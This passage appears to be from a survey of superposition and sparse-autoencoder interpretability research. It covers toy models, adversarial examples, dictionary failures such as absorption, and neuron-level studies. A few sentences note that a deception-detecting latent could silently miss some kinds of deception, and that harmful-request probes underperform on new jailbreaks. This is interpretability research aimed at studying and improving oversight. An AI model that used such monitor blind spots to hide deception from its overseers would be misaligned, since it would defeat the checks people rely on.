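Their alternative connects each neuron to a random selection of features, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1, so that it fires when at least two of its inputs are present. Suppose each of 10,000 neurons reads a tenth of the 1,000 features. About 100 neurons then read both A and B, and their average activation shows whether both features are present. If both are, these neurons all fire and the average is at least 1. If A is present with an unrelated feature C instead, only about ten of the 100 fire, the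 ones that also read C, and the average is about 0.1. A later layer can easily distinguish these cases, so 10,000 neurons can compute almost 500,000 functions, provided that few features are present at once.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, if the number of features present at once is fixed, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the total number of features. If the inputs are in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as the square root of the number of features. These results describe growth rates and can't be used to estimate the size of a real layer. Shi and colleagues calculated that the logarithmic factor in the first result is about 25 billion for a million features.

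Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved a limit in the other direction by counting how much information the weights must contain. Suppose an architecture must be able to compute any list of a million pairs, in any order, with suitable weights. Specifying one of the possible orders takes about 18.5 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, that requires at least 2.3 million weights, or a layer with about 1,500 inputs and 1,500 neurons. In general, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. Doubling a layer's width therefore only about quadruples the number of features it can compute, although it can square the number it stores.

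Adler and Shavit's limit applies to architectures that can be set to perform any task in a large family. The layer of Hänni and colleagues always performs the same task, so it can compute far more than n² pairs without breaking the limit. A network that computes only one particular set of functions may therefore require fewer neurons than the limit suggests. Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. It makes no errors when at most two inputs are present, and its output can serve as the input to another network of the same kind.

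Errors are the main difficulty in deep networks. *Circuits in superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) describes a way that many small circuits could share one large network. Active circuits leak signal into idle ones, whose weights are still there, and this signal returns as noise in the next layer. This is the largest source of error, and it appears only from the second layer on, so a one-layer experiment can't test whether a network can work despite it. An earlier version of the construction got this calculation wrong, and its errors would have grown too large. In the corrected version, capacity again grows with the square of the network's width. Each circuit must also use only a small share of the neurons, which Linsefors expects to be true of nearly any such scheme.

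Hänni and colleagues add a layer after each computing layer to correct the errors that noise causes. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a network d neurons wide could then imitate a circuit d^1.5 wide, or about 32,000 features per layer for 1,000 neurons. Small changes to GPT-2's activations often hardly affect its output, which hints at such error correction, but Hänni and colleagues call this weak evidence.

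They also found that a sufficiently wide layer with random, untrained weights already lets a linear probe detect whether both features in any given pair are present. A successful probe of a trained network may therefore find a combination that the network computes by accident and never uses.

### Does training find these solutions?

The absolute-value experiment couldn't measure how much extra computation superposition makes possible. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition by making the features rarer, which also changes the task, so the losses weren't comparable. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun and colleagues (2025) used a task with a clearer baseline. A network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. If it computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, its loss per feature would be 0.083. The trained network's loss was lower, which suggested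 that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Braun and colleagues called this compressed computation, and already suspected it might not be quite the same as computation in superposition.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, a result they first presented in 2025, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stored its 100 inputs along fixed random directions in a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions. Because these directions overlapped slightly, a little of every other input leaked into each output. The neurons' actual target was therefore

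y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a matrix that records the overlaps. When Bhagat and colleagues removed Mx, the network no longer beat the standard of 0.083. A network that had learned with the mixing also lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without the mixing. Up to a point, more mixing produced a lower loss. They couldn't fully explain how the mixing helps, and Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single runs, but the evidence that the advantage depends on it is strong.

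One of the same researchers has since found a version that does seem to work. A network trained on the fourth power of its errors, without the mixing, handles all 100 inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) worked out how in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*. Each input activates its own combination of five to seven neurons. When they moved the activations for one input onto the neurons for another, the output switched to the second input every time. Networks that handled only half the inputs had a loss at least 26 times higher. The main drawback is that the network systematically underestimates, giving about 81% of the correct value, though this reduces leakage into other outputs.

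This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition in a single layer. But squared error doesn't produce it in this network, and language models are usually trained with a third kind of loss. In another task, described in the forum post *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models*, a network had to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. Some of its neurons worked as the theory predicted, but others used a strategy that doesn't involve superposition.

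### Connections that exist only because features overlap

Even a complete list of a network's features wouldn't make its weights easy to read. Researchers can calculate the effective weight between a feature in one layer and a feature in another by following the path from the first feature's direction, through the network's actual weights, to the second's. Some of these effective weights do something useful, but others exist only because the feature directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call the latter interference weights in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*.

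In the toy model's pentagon, for example, the network only has to copy five features, so each should connect only to itself. But because the directions overlap, every feature also has a weight to each of the other four, which makes 20 of the 25 weights interference weights.

These weights affect the network's output, so they aren't a mistake in the analysis. But they generally don't help the network, and there isn't a reason behind each one. They are also extremely numerous. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that large models may need billions of features. They consider interference weights a possible "fundamental bottleneck" to understanding a whole network from its weights. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how a model reached its output on one particular input, were largely a way around this problem. Most features are absent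 on a single input, so most interference weights have no effect.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, interference weights and useful weights overlapped in size for a feature that detects base64 text, so ignoring small weights would not separate the two. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a toy model that stored 128 features in 16 dimensions and had to combine them in a set pattern instead of copying them.

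Toy models also make it possible to define interference exactly. One definition is the difference between a weight and the value it would have in an ideal network with room for every feature. Another treats a weight as useful if removing it raises the loss. These definitions can disagree, as with the helpful overlap between "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia experiments. An ideal network would copy each word separately, so the connection between them is interference under the first definition. But removing it would raise the loss, so it is useful under the second.

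Both definitions take too much computation to apply to every weight in a large model, so Olah and colleagues tried easier-to-compute signs that a weight is useful, such as its size, its average effect and how often it has any effect. The results looked much more promising when they measured how much the selected weights contributed to lowering the loss than when they counted the useful weights they had found, because missing a minor weight does little harm.

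Comparing networks trained from different random starting weights may also help distinguish useful weights from interference. In a toy model with 100 features in 20 dimensions, the useful weights were positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Researchers had seen a similar pattern between two real language models. But the method is less reliable if training tends to arrange features the same way each time, and Olah and colleagues had to choose their more complicated toy task carefully to avoid this. They describe all of these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

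They aren't fully convinced, but they think researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying what a model has learned to do. The weights could matter more when someone chooses inputs to make a model fail.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often in a way people hardly notice, to make a network give a wrong answer. Superposition could explain how this works. Interference is normally small because few features are present and their errors partly cancel. An attacker can change many features slightly, choosing the changes so that the errors add up.

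Suppose a layer has 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, and each of the other features has an overlap of either 0.032 or −0.032 with feature 1. Changing each of those other features by 0.001 gives a total change of length 0.1, because √(10,000 × 0.001²) = 0.1. If each change has the same sign as that feature's overlap, the reading of feature 1 rises by 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.032 = 0.32. Changing feature 1 itself by 0.1 would shift the reading by only 0.1.

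Elhage and colleagues tested this in their toy model, with attacks no longer than a tenth of the average input. As superposition formed, the network became more than three times as vulnerable, and its vulnerability closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks from the weights because the usual search method failed when most ReLUs were at zero. Training the network to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks 80% as long as the input. They hesitated to say how much of this applies to real networks, since there are other good explanations of adversarial examples.

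Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found in toy models that changing the amount of superposition changed how well the networks resisted adversarial attacks, and that training the networks to resist attacks changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could test only the effect of training on superposition, because nobody has a way to control superposition in such a network. They measured superposition there indirectly, by how accurately a sparse autoencoder could rebuild the activations. That accuracy could also improve for other reasons. According to Shi and colleagues, Bereska and colleagues used a different measure and found that the number of features can rise as networks become more resistant.

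Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, made more precise predictions. They trained small classifiers with fewer dimensions than categories and calculated the most effective attack from how the categories' directions overlapped. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed in almost the same direction as the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. The theory also explains why an attack on one network often works on another. When correlations in the data led separately trained networks towards the same arrangement of features, the share of attacks that transferred rose from 5% to 98%. When the networks had as many dimensions as categories, all 1,000 attacks failed.

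These are strong results for small networks with too few dimensions. In larger image networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that the attacks matched the interference more closely as they narrowed a layer near the end. This is only a correlation, however, and they treated the output categories as the features. Overlap between categories can't explain most adversarial examples, since an ordinary classifier for ten categories has many more than ten dimensions and is still easy to attack. If superposition is responsible there too, the overlaps must be between features inside the network, which nobody can yet list.

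## Pulling features apart with sparse autoencoders

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to produce the missing list of features and to test the theory. If a layer's activations are sparse sums of many fixed directions, a suitable method should be able to recover those directions from the activations alone.

Anthropic's researchers chose to decompose activations after training partly because they had tried to train language models without superposition, in some cases allowing only one neuron to fire at a time, and the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off. Suppose that features A, B, C and D are equally common, never occur together, and each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next token perfectly after A but otherwise has three equally likely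 options, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has two equally likely options, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even without superposition. The researchers concluded that changes in architecture couldn't make a language model fully monosemantic.

### How the autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a network with one hidden layer, usually much wider than its input. It takes in an activation vector h from the model under study and tries to reproduce it. Each hidden unit, or latent, has a list of weights e for detecting something in h, and a direction d that it adds to the output. The strength of latent i is

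fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(h − c) + bᵢ)

and the reconstruction is

ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where c and the b's are learned constants. The list of d's is the dictionary. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce

L = |h − ĥ|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

averaged over a huge number of activation vectors. The squared term measures the reconstruction error, and the rest is the sparsity penalty. Bricken and colleagues fix the length of each d at 1, because otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making the strengths smaller and the directions longer.

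As in compressed sensing, many combinations of directions can produce the same vector, so the autoencoder needs the penalty to select among them. Suppose c is zero, h is (0.6, 0.8), and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could use the first two directions with strengths of 0.6 and 0.8, for a penalty of 1.4λ, or the third alone with a strength of 1, for a penalty of λ. Both reconstruct h perfectly, so the single direction is favoured because its penalty is lower. Over billions of examples, training therefore favours directions that can account for many activation vectors with little contribution from others.

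The penalty also makes latents weaker than they should be. If only one latent is active and its correct strength is s, the loss is lowest at s − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a feature with a strength of 1 comes out as 0.9, and one with a strength of 0.1 or less comes out as 0.

Researchers have to choose λ and the dictionary size without knowing the right values in advance. A small dictionary has to merge related features, while a large one takes more compute to train and may have many latents that never fire. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure a dictionary's quality, but the information-based measure they tried didn't generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. They relied instead on a mixture of inspection, reconstruction error and how often latents fired.

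More powerful algorithms for sparse coding already existed, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might recover information from the activations that the model itself can't use. An autoencoder detects each feature with one weighted sum and a ReLU, which is about what a layer of neurons can do.

### A one-layer language model

The one-layer transformer in the 2023 study had 512 neurons and a residual stream with 128 dimensions. The researchers trained it on 100 billion tokens of text, then trained autoencoders on eight billion of its MLP activation vectors. The autoencoders had between 512 and 131,072 latents. Most of the detailed work used one with 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million.

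Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 neurons and latents without knowing which were which. The SoLU ratings had considered only the strongest activations, so this time the examples covered the whole range. Scores went up to 14 and depended on how specific an interpretation was and how well it fitted both the text and the neuron's or latent's effect on the model's predictions. The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn couldn't form a hypothesis about it. For latents, the median score for a range of activations was 12.

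The gap is very large, though it comes from a single rater and a tiny model. Latents also did better in an automated test. Anthropic's model Claude described each neuron or latent, then used the description to judge which tokens that neuron or latent would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The best-documented latent responds to Arabic script, which the researchers chose partly because a computer can easily recognise it. Such text makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The share is 25% where the latent is barely active and 98% where it is strongly active. The latent doesn't fire on every Arabic token. In several places it doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", but another latent for Arabic fires in exactly those places.

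The autoencoder was trained only on the layer's activations, without information about how the model used them, so the latent's effect on the output is a separate test of the interpretation. When the researchers removed the latent's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. They also held the latent at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers, and the model produced text that fitted the interpretation.

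No single neuron responds to the same text as the latent. The latent's direction has weights of magnitude 0.1 or more on 27 neurons, and the three largest in magnitude are negative. The neuron whose activations match it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages, including a little Arabic. Superposition could explain that mixture, since a passage is rarely in two languages at once. In a comment published with the paper, Neel Nanda reported a similar pattern in another one-layer model. Only 4% of the latents corresponded well to one neuron and another 4% to two to ten neurons, while the rest were spread over many.

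Cunningham and colleagues developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They too were looking for the directions that superposition predicts, and in a six-layer model they also found latents that were much easier to interpret than neurons. Bricken and colleagues credit Lee Sharkey, a member of that group, with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic still treated them as one option among several.

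### Millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

It was still unclear whether the method would work on a large model. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The researchers trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each dictionary, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. In the largest, 65% never fired, but almost 12 million did.

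Many of these latents were more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. The latent for the Golden Gate Bridge fired on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on photographs of it, although the dictionary had been trained only on text. When the researchers fixed this latent at ten times its highest normal value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The researchers tested their interpretation of another latent, which seemed to represent errors in code, more rigorously by trying to disprove it. The latent fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, which suggests it wasn't detecting typing errors in general. It also fired on similar mistakes in two other programming languages, and on division by zero and invalid inputs, which involve no misspelling. Raising the latent's activation made the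 model invent an error message for a correct program, and lowering it on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault.

These experiments show that the directions have meaningful effects on the rest of the model. They are weaker evidence that its activations are sparse sums, because researchers can also use simpler methods to find directions that change behaviour, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. Setting a latent to ten times its normal maximum also provides little evidence about what it does at ordinary strengths.

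### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries contain different latents as well as more of them. In the one-layer model, the dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary with 4,096 had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting.

Some of the divisions are informative. Of the three base64 latents, one responded more strongly to letters and another to digits. The researchers didn't understand the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 containing ordinary text. They hadn't expected such a small model to make that distinction. But the splitting has no obvious end. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as mathematics.

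Bricken and colleagues suggested that the model has a definite set of features in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of each cluster. If so, getting the number of features exactly right doesn't matter much. They also admitted that the true number may not be meaningful, for example if some features form continuous curves. Later work makes it harder to treat even a single latent as a basic unit. When Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of the first, it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

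The latents also depend on the random starting point. Bricken and colleagues trained a second copy of their transformer from different random weights, with its own dictionary, and looked there for the best match for each latent. The Arabic latent had a close match, with a correlation of 0.91. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So most latents are not accidents of one run, but many differ noticeably between runs. The experiment changed both the transformer and the dictionary, so we can't tell which caused the differences.

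Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes a latent misleading. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a latent in Google's Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect words starting with S. It fired on most of them but not on "short", although the model could spell the word. A separate latent for "short" fired instead and carried the first-letter information. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of that latent's direction, the latent no longer significantly affected the model's answer about the first letter.

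The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions u and v of length 1, and that the word "short" activates both with a strength of 1. Two separate latents would incur a penalty of 2λ. A single latent with the direction (u + v)/√2 can reproduce the same vector with a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can combine the two directions in one latent and leave the general "starts with S" latent inactive for that word. The same pressure to use fewer directions made the method work in the earlier example.

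Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published, and it was worse in larger and sparser dictionaries. Someone who used a latent for deception to monitor a model could therefore miss particular kinds of deception without any warning. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that a modified loss known as Matryoshka seems to have reduced absorption substantially.

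### What the reconstruction leaves out

A dictionary is an incomplete account of a model if the model performs much worse when ĥ replaces h. In the one-layer model, replacing h with the 4,096-latent dictionary's reconstruction preserved 79% of the MLP layer's reduction in loss. The largest dictionary preserved 94.5%.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that percentages like these make dictionaries look better than they are. The baseline is a model with the activations set to zero, which in a large model can be almost useless. Suppose the loss is normally 2, rises to 3 with the reconstruction, and would be 13 with zeros. The dictionary then recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%, but a rise from 2 to 3 makes a language model far worse.

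Bushnaq prefers to ask how much computing power it would take to train an ordinary model that performs equally badly. In the best result Bushnaq knew of, an OpenAI dictionary with 16 million latents left GPT-4 performing like a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Most dictionaries probably did worse, and each affected only one layer. Tracing a circuit through several layers would require several substitutions, and the errors could add up. The conversion to computing power depends on uncertain scaling curves, but it shows how much of a model's ability can depend on what a dictionary misses.

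The share of variation that a dictionary explains is also hard to interpret. *StefanHex's Shortform* tests k-means, which sorts activation vectors into groups and replaces each vector with its group's average. This method doesn't add features together, yet it explained 72% to 87% of the variation, about as much as a basic sparse autoencoder but less than better ones. StefanHex doesn't consider this evidence for or against sparse autoencoders. But it means a figure such as the 65% for Claude 3 Sonnet can't by itself show that activations are sums of sparse features.

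### Readable latents in untrained networks

If the latents reflect what a model has learned, a network that has learned nothing should yield worse ones. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. The resulting dictionary contained many latents for single tokens, such as "file", and others that made little sense.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each latent, and the latent's score measured how well the model could use that description to recognise where the latent had fired. In the smallest models, latents from random networks scored fairly low, but in the larger ones their scores were often close to those from trained networks.

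A random network can produce readable latents because it still gives each token a consistent vector. A latent that fires only on the word "file" is easy to describe, even if the network has learned nothing about files. When Heap and colleagues replaced the token vectors with fresh noise at every occurrence, the interpretability scores fell to about chance.

In the later layers of the trained networks, though, latents responded to a wider range of tokens, as we would expect of more abstract features, while those in random networks mostly responded to only one or a few. The result undermines average readability scores as evidence of what training has added, but it doesn't cast doubt on the code-error latent, which a random network would be unlikely to produce.

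### Comparisons with simple probes

By 2025, researchers were asking whether dictionaries could do anything useful that simpler methods couldn't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding from a headline whether the story had run on the front page. The paper compared probes that used a few latents with ordinary probes on the full activations. If latents correspond to real concepts, a probe that uses only a few of them should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns, especially when data are scarce or unreliable.

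To make the comparison fair, the researchers imagined someone who tries several methods and keeps whichever does best on a separate set of examples, then added the latent-based probes to that person's options. With plenty of data, this person would have chosen the latent-based probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result on new examples was slightly worse than without them. The probes also didn't help when examples were few or unbalanced, or when labels were wrong. When the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance by being in another language, the latent-based probes often did worse than ordinary ones. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared when they looked hard for a better baseline, although they had wanted the dictionaries to do better.

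Smith and colleagues chose a task closer to safety work, detecting whether a user is asking a chatbot for help with something harmful. They tested the probes on new kinds of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the dictionary further on chat data closed only about half of that gap.

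One possible reason is that the model may not represent harmful intent as a single feature, in which case the probe could be combining many features and the dictionary might be working correctly. Another is that the dictionary failed to find the feature. Smith and colleagues have some evidence that the dictionary loses relevant information, because an ordinary probe did significantly worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals. They decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in the method.

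Results on steering language models with sparse autoencoders are disputed. The AxBench study reported that even simple baselines work better, but according to a later paper mentioned in *Methodological disaster zone*, a Stanford University page, autoencoders can perform better.

These comparisons favour probes because they test properties that someone has already named and labelled. A probe needs those labels, whereas a dictionary may reveal a property nobody had thought of. In the DeepMind project, the team learned from the latents that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket, and corrected the data. That may have helped the ordinary probe, which could otherwise have relied on the same differences. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods can also uncover such problems, so even here the dictionary's advantage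 may just be convenience.

### How researchers use dictionaries in 2026

In its June 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's interpretability team describes this kind of exploration as its typical use of dictionaries. Researchers start with a conversation in which a model behaves worryingly and look at which latents are active. Some may correspond to a general tendency, such as signs of distress or an awareness of being tested. The team can then use those latents as probes to monitor other conversations, or include them in attribution graphs.

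The main difficulty is the number of active latents. An autoencoder produces a separate set for every token, so even a short conversation can produce thousands or millions of latent activations, many of which concern grammar or the choice of a particular word. The team therefore tried averaging the model's activations over each turn before training the autoencoder.

In one example, a model said the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95. The strongest ordinary latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged latent concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the turn-averaged description 77% of the time. But that description was less distinctive. The judge could use it to pick the right turn out of ten 74% of the time, compared with 95% for the ordinary latents. The team presents the results as preliminary.

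This use is more modest than the one researchers had in mind in 2023. A dictionary that misses some features and splits others arbitrarily can't serve as a complete list, but it can still help researchers decide where to look, because they can check each lead by other means.

### What this implies for superposition

A dictionary with 4,096 latents for 512 neurons doesn't prove that the layer is in superposition. The researchers chose 4,096, and the sparsity penalty can produce extra latents even without superposition. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has perpendicular directions for French and cooking, and French recipes are common. An autoencoder with three latents may learn one for French, one for cooking and one for French cooking, because activating the combined latent has a lower penalty than activating two separate ones, as in absorption. All three would be readable, and steering with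 any of them would have the expected effect. The autoencoder would have more latents than the layer has dimensions, even though the layer has only two features.

The Arabic latent doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the model uses a direction that no single neuron represents, but this would also be true if the layer had fewer features than neurons and had rotated them. Bricken and colleagues found more specific evidence in what they took to be interference weights. When latents in the two transformers fired on the same text, their small effects on irrelevant tokens were often unrelated. For the Arabic latent, the correlation between the two transformers was 0.91 for activations but only 0.23 for effects on tokens. However, those effects pass through the residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has tokens, so tokens would interfere with one another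 there even if every neuron in the MLP layer were monosemantic.

The failures are just as hard to interpret. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy example with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. The autoencoder recovered the features perfectly when they occurred independently, but not when one occurred only together with another. Neither case involved superposition, so the failure came from the sparsity penalty and the relation between the features. Poor dictionaries are therefore not evidence against superposition unless researchers can rule out causes like this.

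Bushnaq describes a case in which superposition is present and a dictionary still can't represent all the features. Imagine a model that stores 1,000 animals in 50 dimensions, with each dimension representing an attribute such as size or furriness. Some circuits look up facts about elephants, while others use only the size of whatever animal is present. Either the 1,000 animals or the 50 attributes can describe the activations completely, but adding the two descriptions together would count everything twice. A dictionary of animals would turn a simple circuit that reads size into one with a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of attributes would similarly complicate the circuit for elephants. One reader objected that the attributes are the real features and the animals are only combinations of them, which is the same dispute as over "cat plus car".

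Bushnaq suggests starting with the computation instead of the activations. Researchers would try to divide a model's weights into simple circuits, then see which directions each circuit reads and writes. This would also test superposition more directly, because the number of directions would depend on what the model does with them and not on the dictionary size researchers chose.

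## Do the neurons of large language models mix unrelated concepts?

Researchers trained dictionaries because they believed a language model's neurons were too mixed to interpret. Most of the evidence for this dates from 2022 and 2023 and comes from fairly small models. In 2026, several groups studied neurons again, mostly in larger models, and found them much easier to understand. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, because a neuron can fire for unrelated reasons and still have the same effect on the rest of the model each time.

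### Phrases that share neurons

The most detailed evidence for mixing comes from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which used sparse probing. A sparse probe predicts a property of the text from at most k neurons in a layer, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use all of them. When k is 1, the probe uses the single neuron that predicts the property best. The researchers looked for more than 100 properties in seven open language models from the Pythia family, ranging in size from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

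Some of these properties were two-word phrases such as "social security", which means something different from its separate words. For each of 21 such phrases, the researchers found many neurons that fired on the whole phrase but not when either word was paired with a different one. These neurons looked monosemantic at first, but on a much wider range of text they also fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven". In a sample of ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe", so those examples alone would have given a simple but very incomplete picture of what it responded to.

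Several mixed neurons together can identify a phrase that none of them identifies alone. Three neurons in one layer all fired for "social security", and the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens the researchers observed. To see how this can work, suppose each of the three has an activation of 2 for "social security", while any other phrase activates only one of them, at up to 4. One neuron's activation isn't enough to distinguish "social security" from the other phrases, but the sum is 6 for "social security" and at most 4 for any other phrase. A later neuron that adds the three activations with a bias of −5 would therefore fire only for "social security".

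Two-word phrases suit superposition because only one can end at any given token, so they never interfere with each other. The researchers also predicted that neurons working this way would have large input weights and strongly negative biases. They found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the layers.

The compound words show that mixed neurons can together identify one feature, which the car circuit in InceptionV1 did not show. But the researchers added up the three neurons' activations themselves, and a probe can't show whether later layers of the model do the same. Cammarata's objection to the car circuit, that nothing uses the combination, could therefore apply here too.

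In the middle layers, the probes instead found neurons for the general context of a passage, such as French text, US patents or the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron fired on it only in Go code. Setting a single French neuron to zero raised the smallest model's loss on French text by 8%. In the largest model, the rise was only 0.2%, perhaps because that model has about 524,000 neurons instead of 12,000 and relies less on any one of them.

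These context neurons each seemed to have one meaning, but the researchers stressed how hard that is to prove, since a neuron might also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample. Researchers can also see mixing where there is none. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers very well, yet those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were responses to section titles, so the neuron had one meaning that was broader than the researchers had assumed.

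### Descriptions written by a language model

Also in 2023, OpenAI tried to describe neurons automatically. One language model read texts that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description. A model then used this description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, and the description's score measured how well the predictions matched the actual activations. Cammarata, who started the project, reports that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by the project's most generous measure. Neurons also did poorly in blind ratings by Bricken and colleagues that year, with a median score of 0.

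A low score can mean that a neuron has no simple description, that the describing model failed to find one, or that the neuron needed several descriptions and got only one. *NeuronScope* (2026) addresses the last possibility in three open models. It separates the patterns that activate a neuron and revises its explanations by checking them against the neuron's activations. The resulting explanations fitted the activations better than those written in a single pass. This supports the view that many neurons respond to several patterns, but also suggests that researchers can often list those patterns.

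Some researchers still assume that neurons mix unrelated concepts. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* listed polysemantic neurons as one of two main obstacles to reading a transformer's weights directly.

### Small circuits made of neurons

If features were spread over many neurons that each mix unrelated concepts, a circuit made of neurons should need far more parts than one made of dictionary latents. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with simple subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should prefer "are" to "is". In harder versions, another noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

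The researchers estimated how much each neuron contributed to the preference for the right verb. They kept the neurons with the highest estimates and replaced the activations of all the others with their averages. They then calculated how much of the preference survived:

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

Here m is the difference between the model's scores for the right and the wrong verb. The subscripts refer to the model with only the circuit intact, with no neurons intact, and with all of them intact. If the differences are 3.8, 0 and 4, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also averaged only the neurons in the circuit, which should remove the model's preference for the right verb if the circuit is complete.

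About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests. Circuits made of dictionary latents were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had favoured dictionaries partly because those comparisons used the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not the activations of the neurons that produce it. That vector has no privileged basis, and switching to the neurons' activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution removed the dictionaries' remaining advantage.

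In another task, the model had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. Small groups of neurons represented the intermediate step from the city to its state, and changing their activations changed the model's answer.

These results remove one practical argument for dictionaries, which also leave part of the activations unexplained. The results are weaker evidence about whether each neuron has only one meaning. A neuron in the grammar circuit could respond to both plural nouns and chemical formulas, and a test that uses only sentences about parents and secretaries would never reveal the response to chemical formulas.

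### One main job per pole

Neurons in many current models can have large negative activations as well as large positive ones. Cammarata treats the two signs separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata's group estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% have two related jobs, and the group does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

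Cammarata warns against taking the 90% too literally, because it depends on how far someone looks into the weak activations and what they count as one concept. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and someone has to decide whether these all belong to one concept. The tools also make mistakes. One listed unrelated concepts for the Titanic neuron because it used only the text before each activation and missed the next word, which was often "boat".

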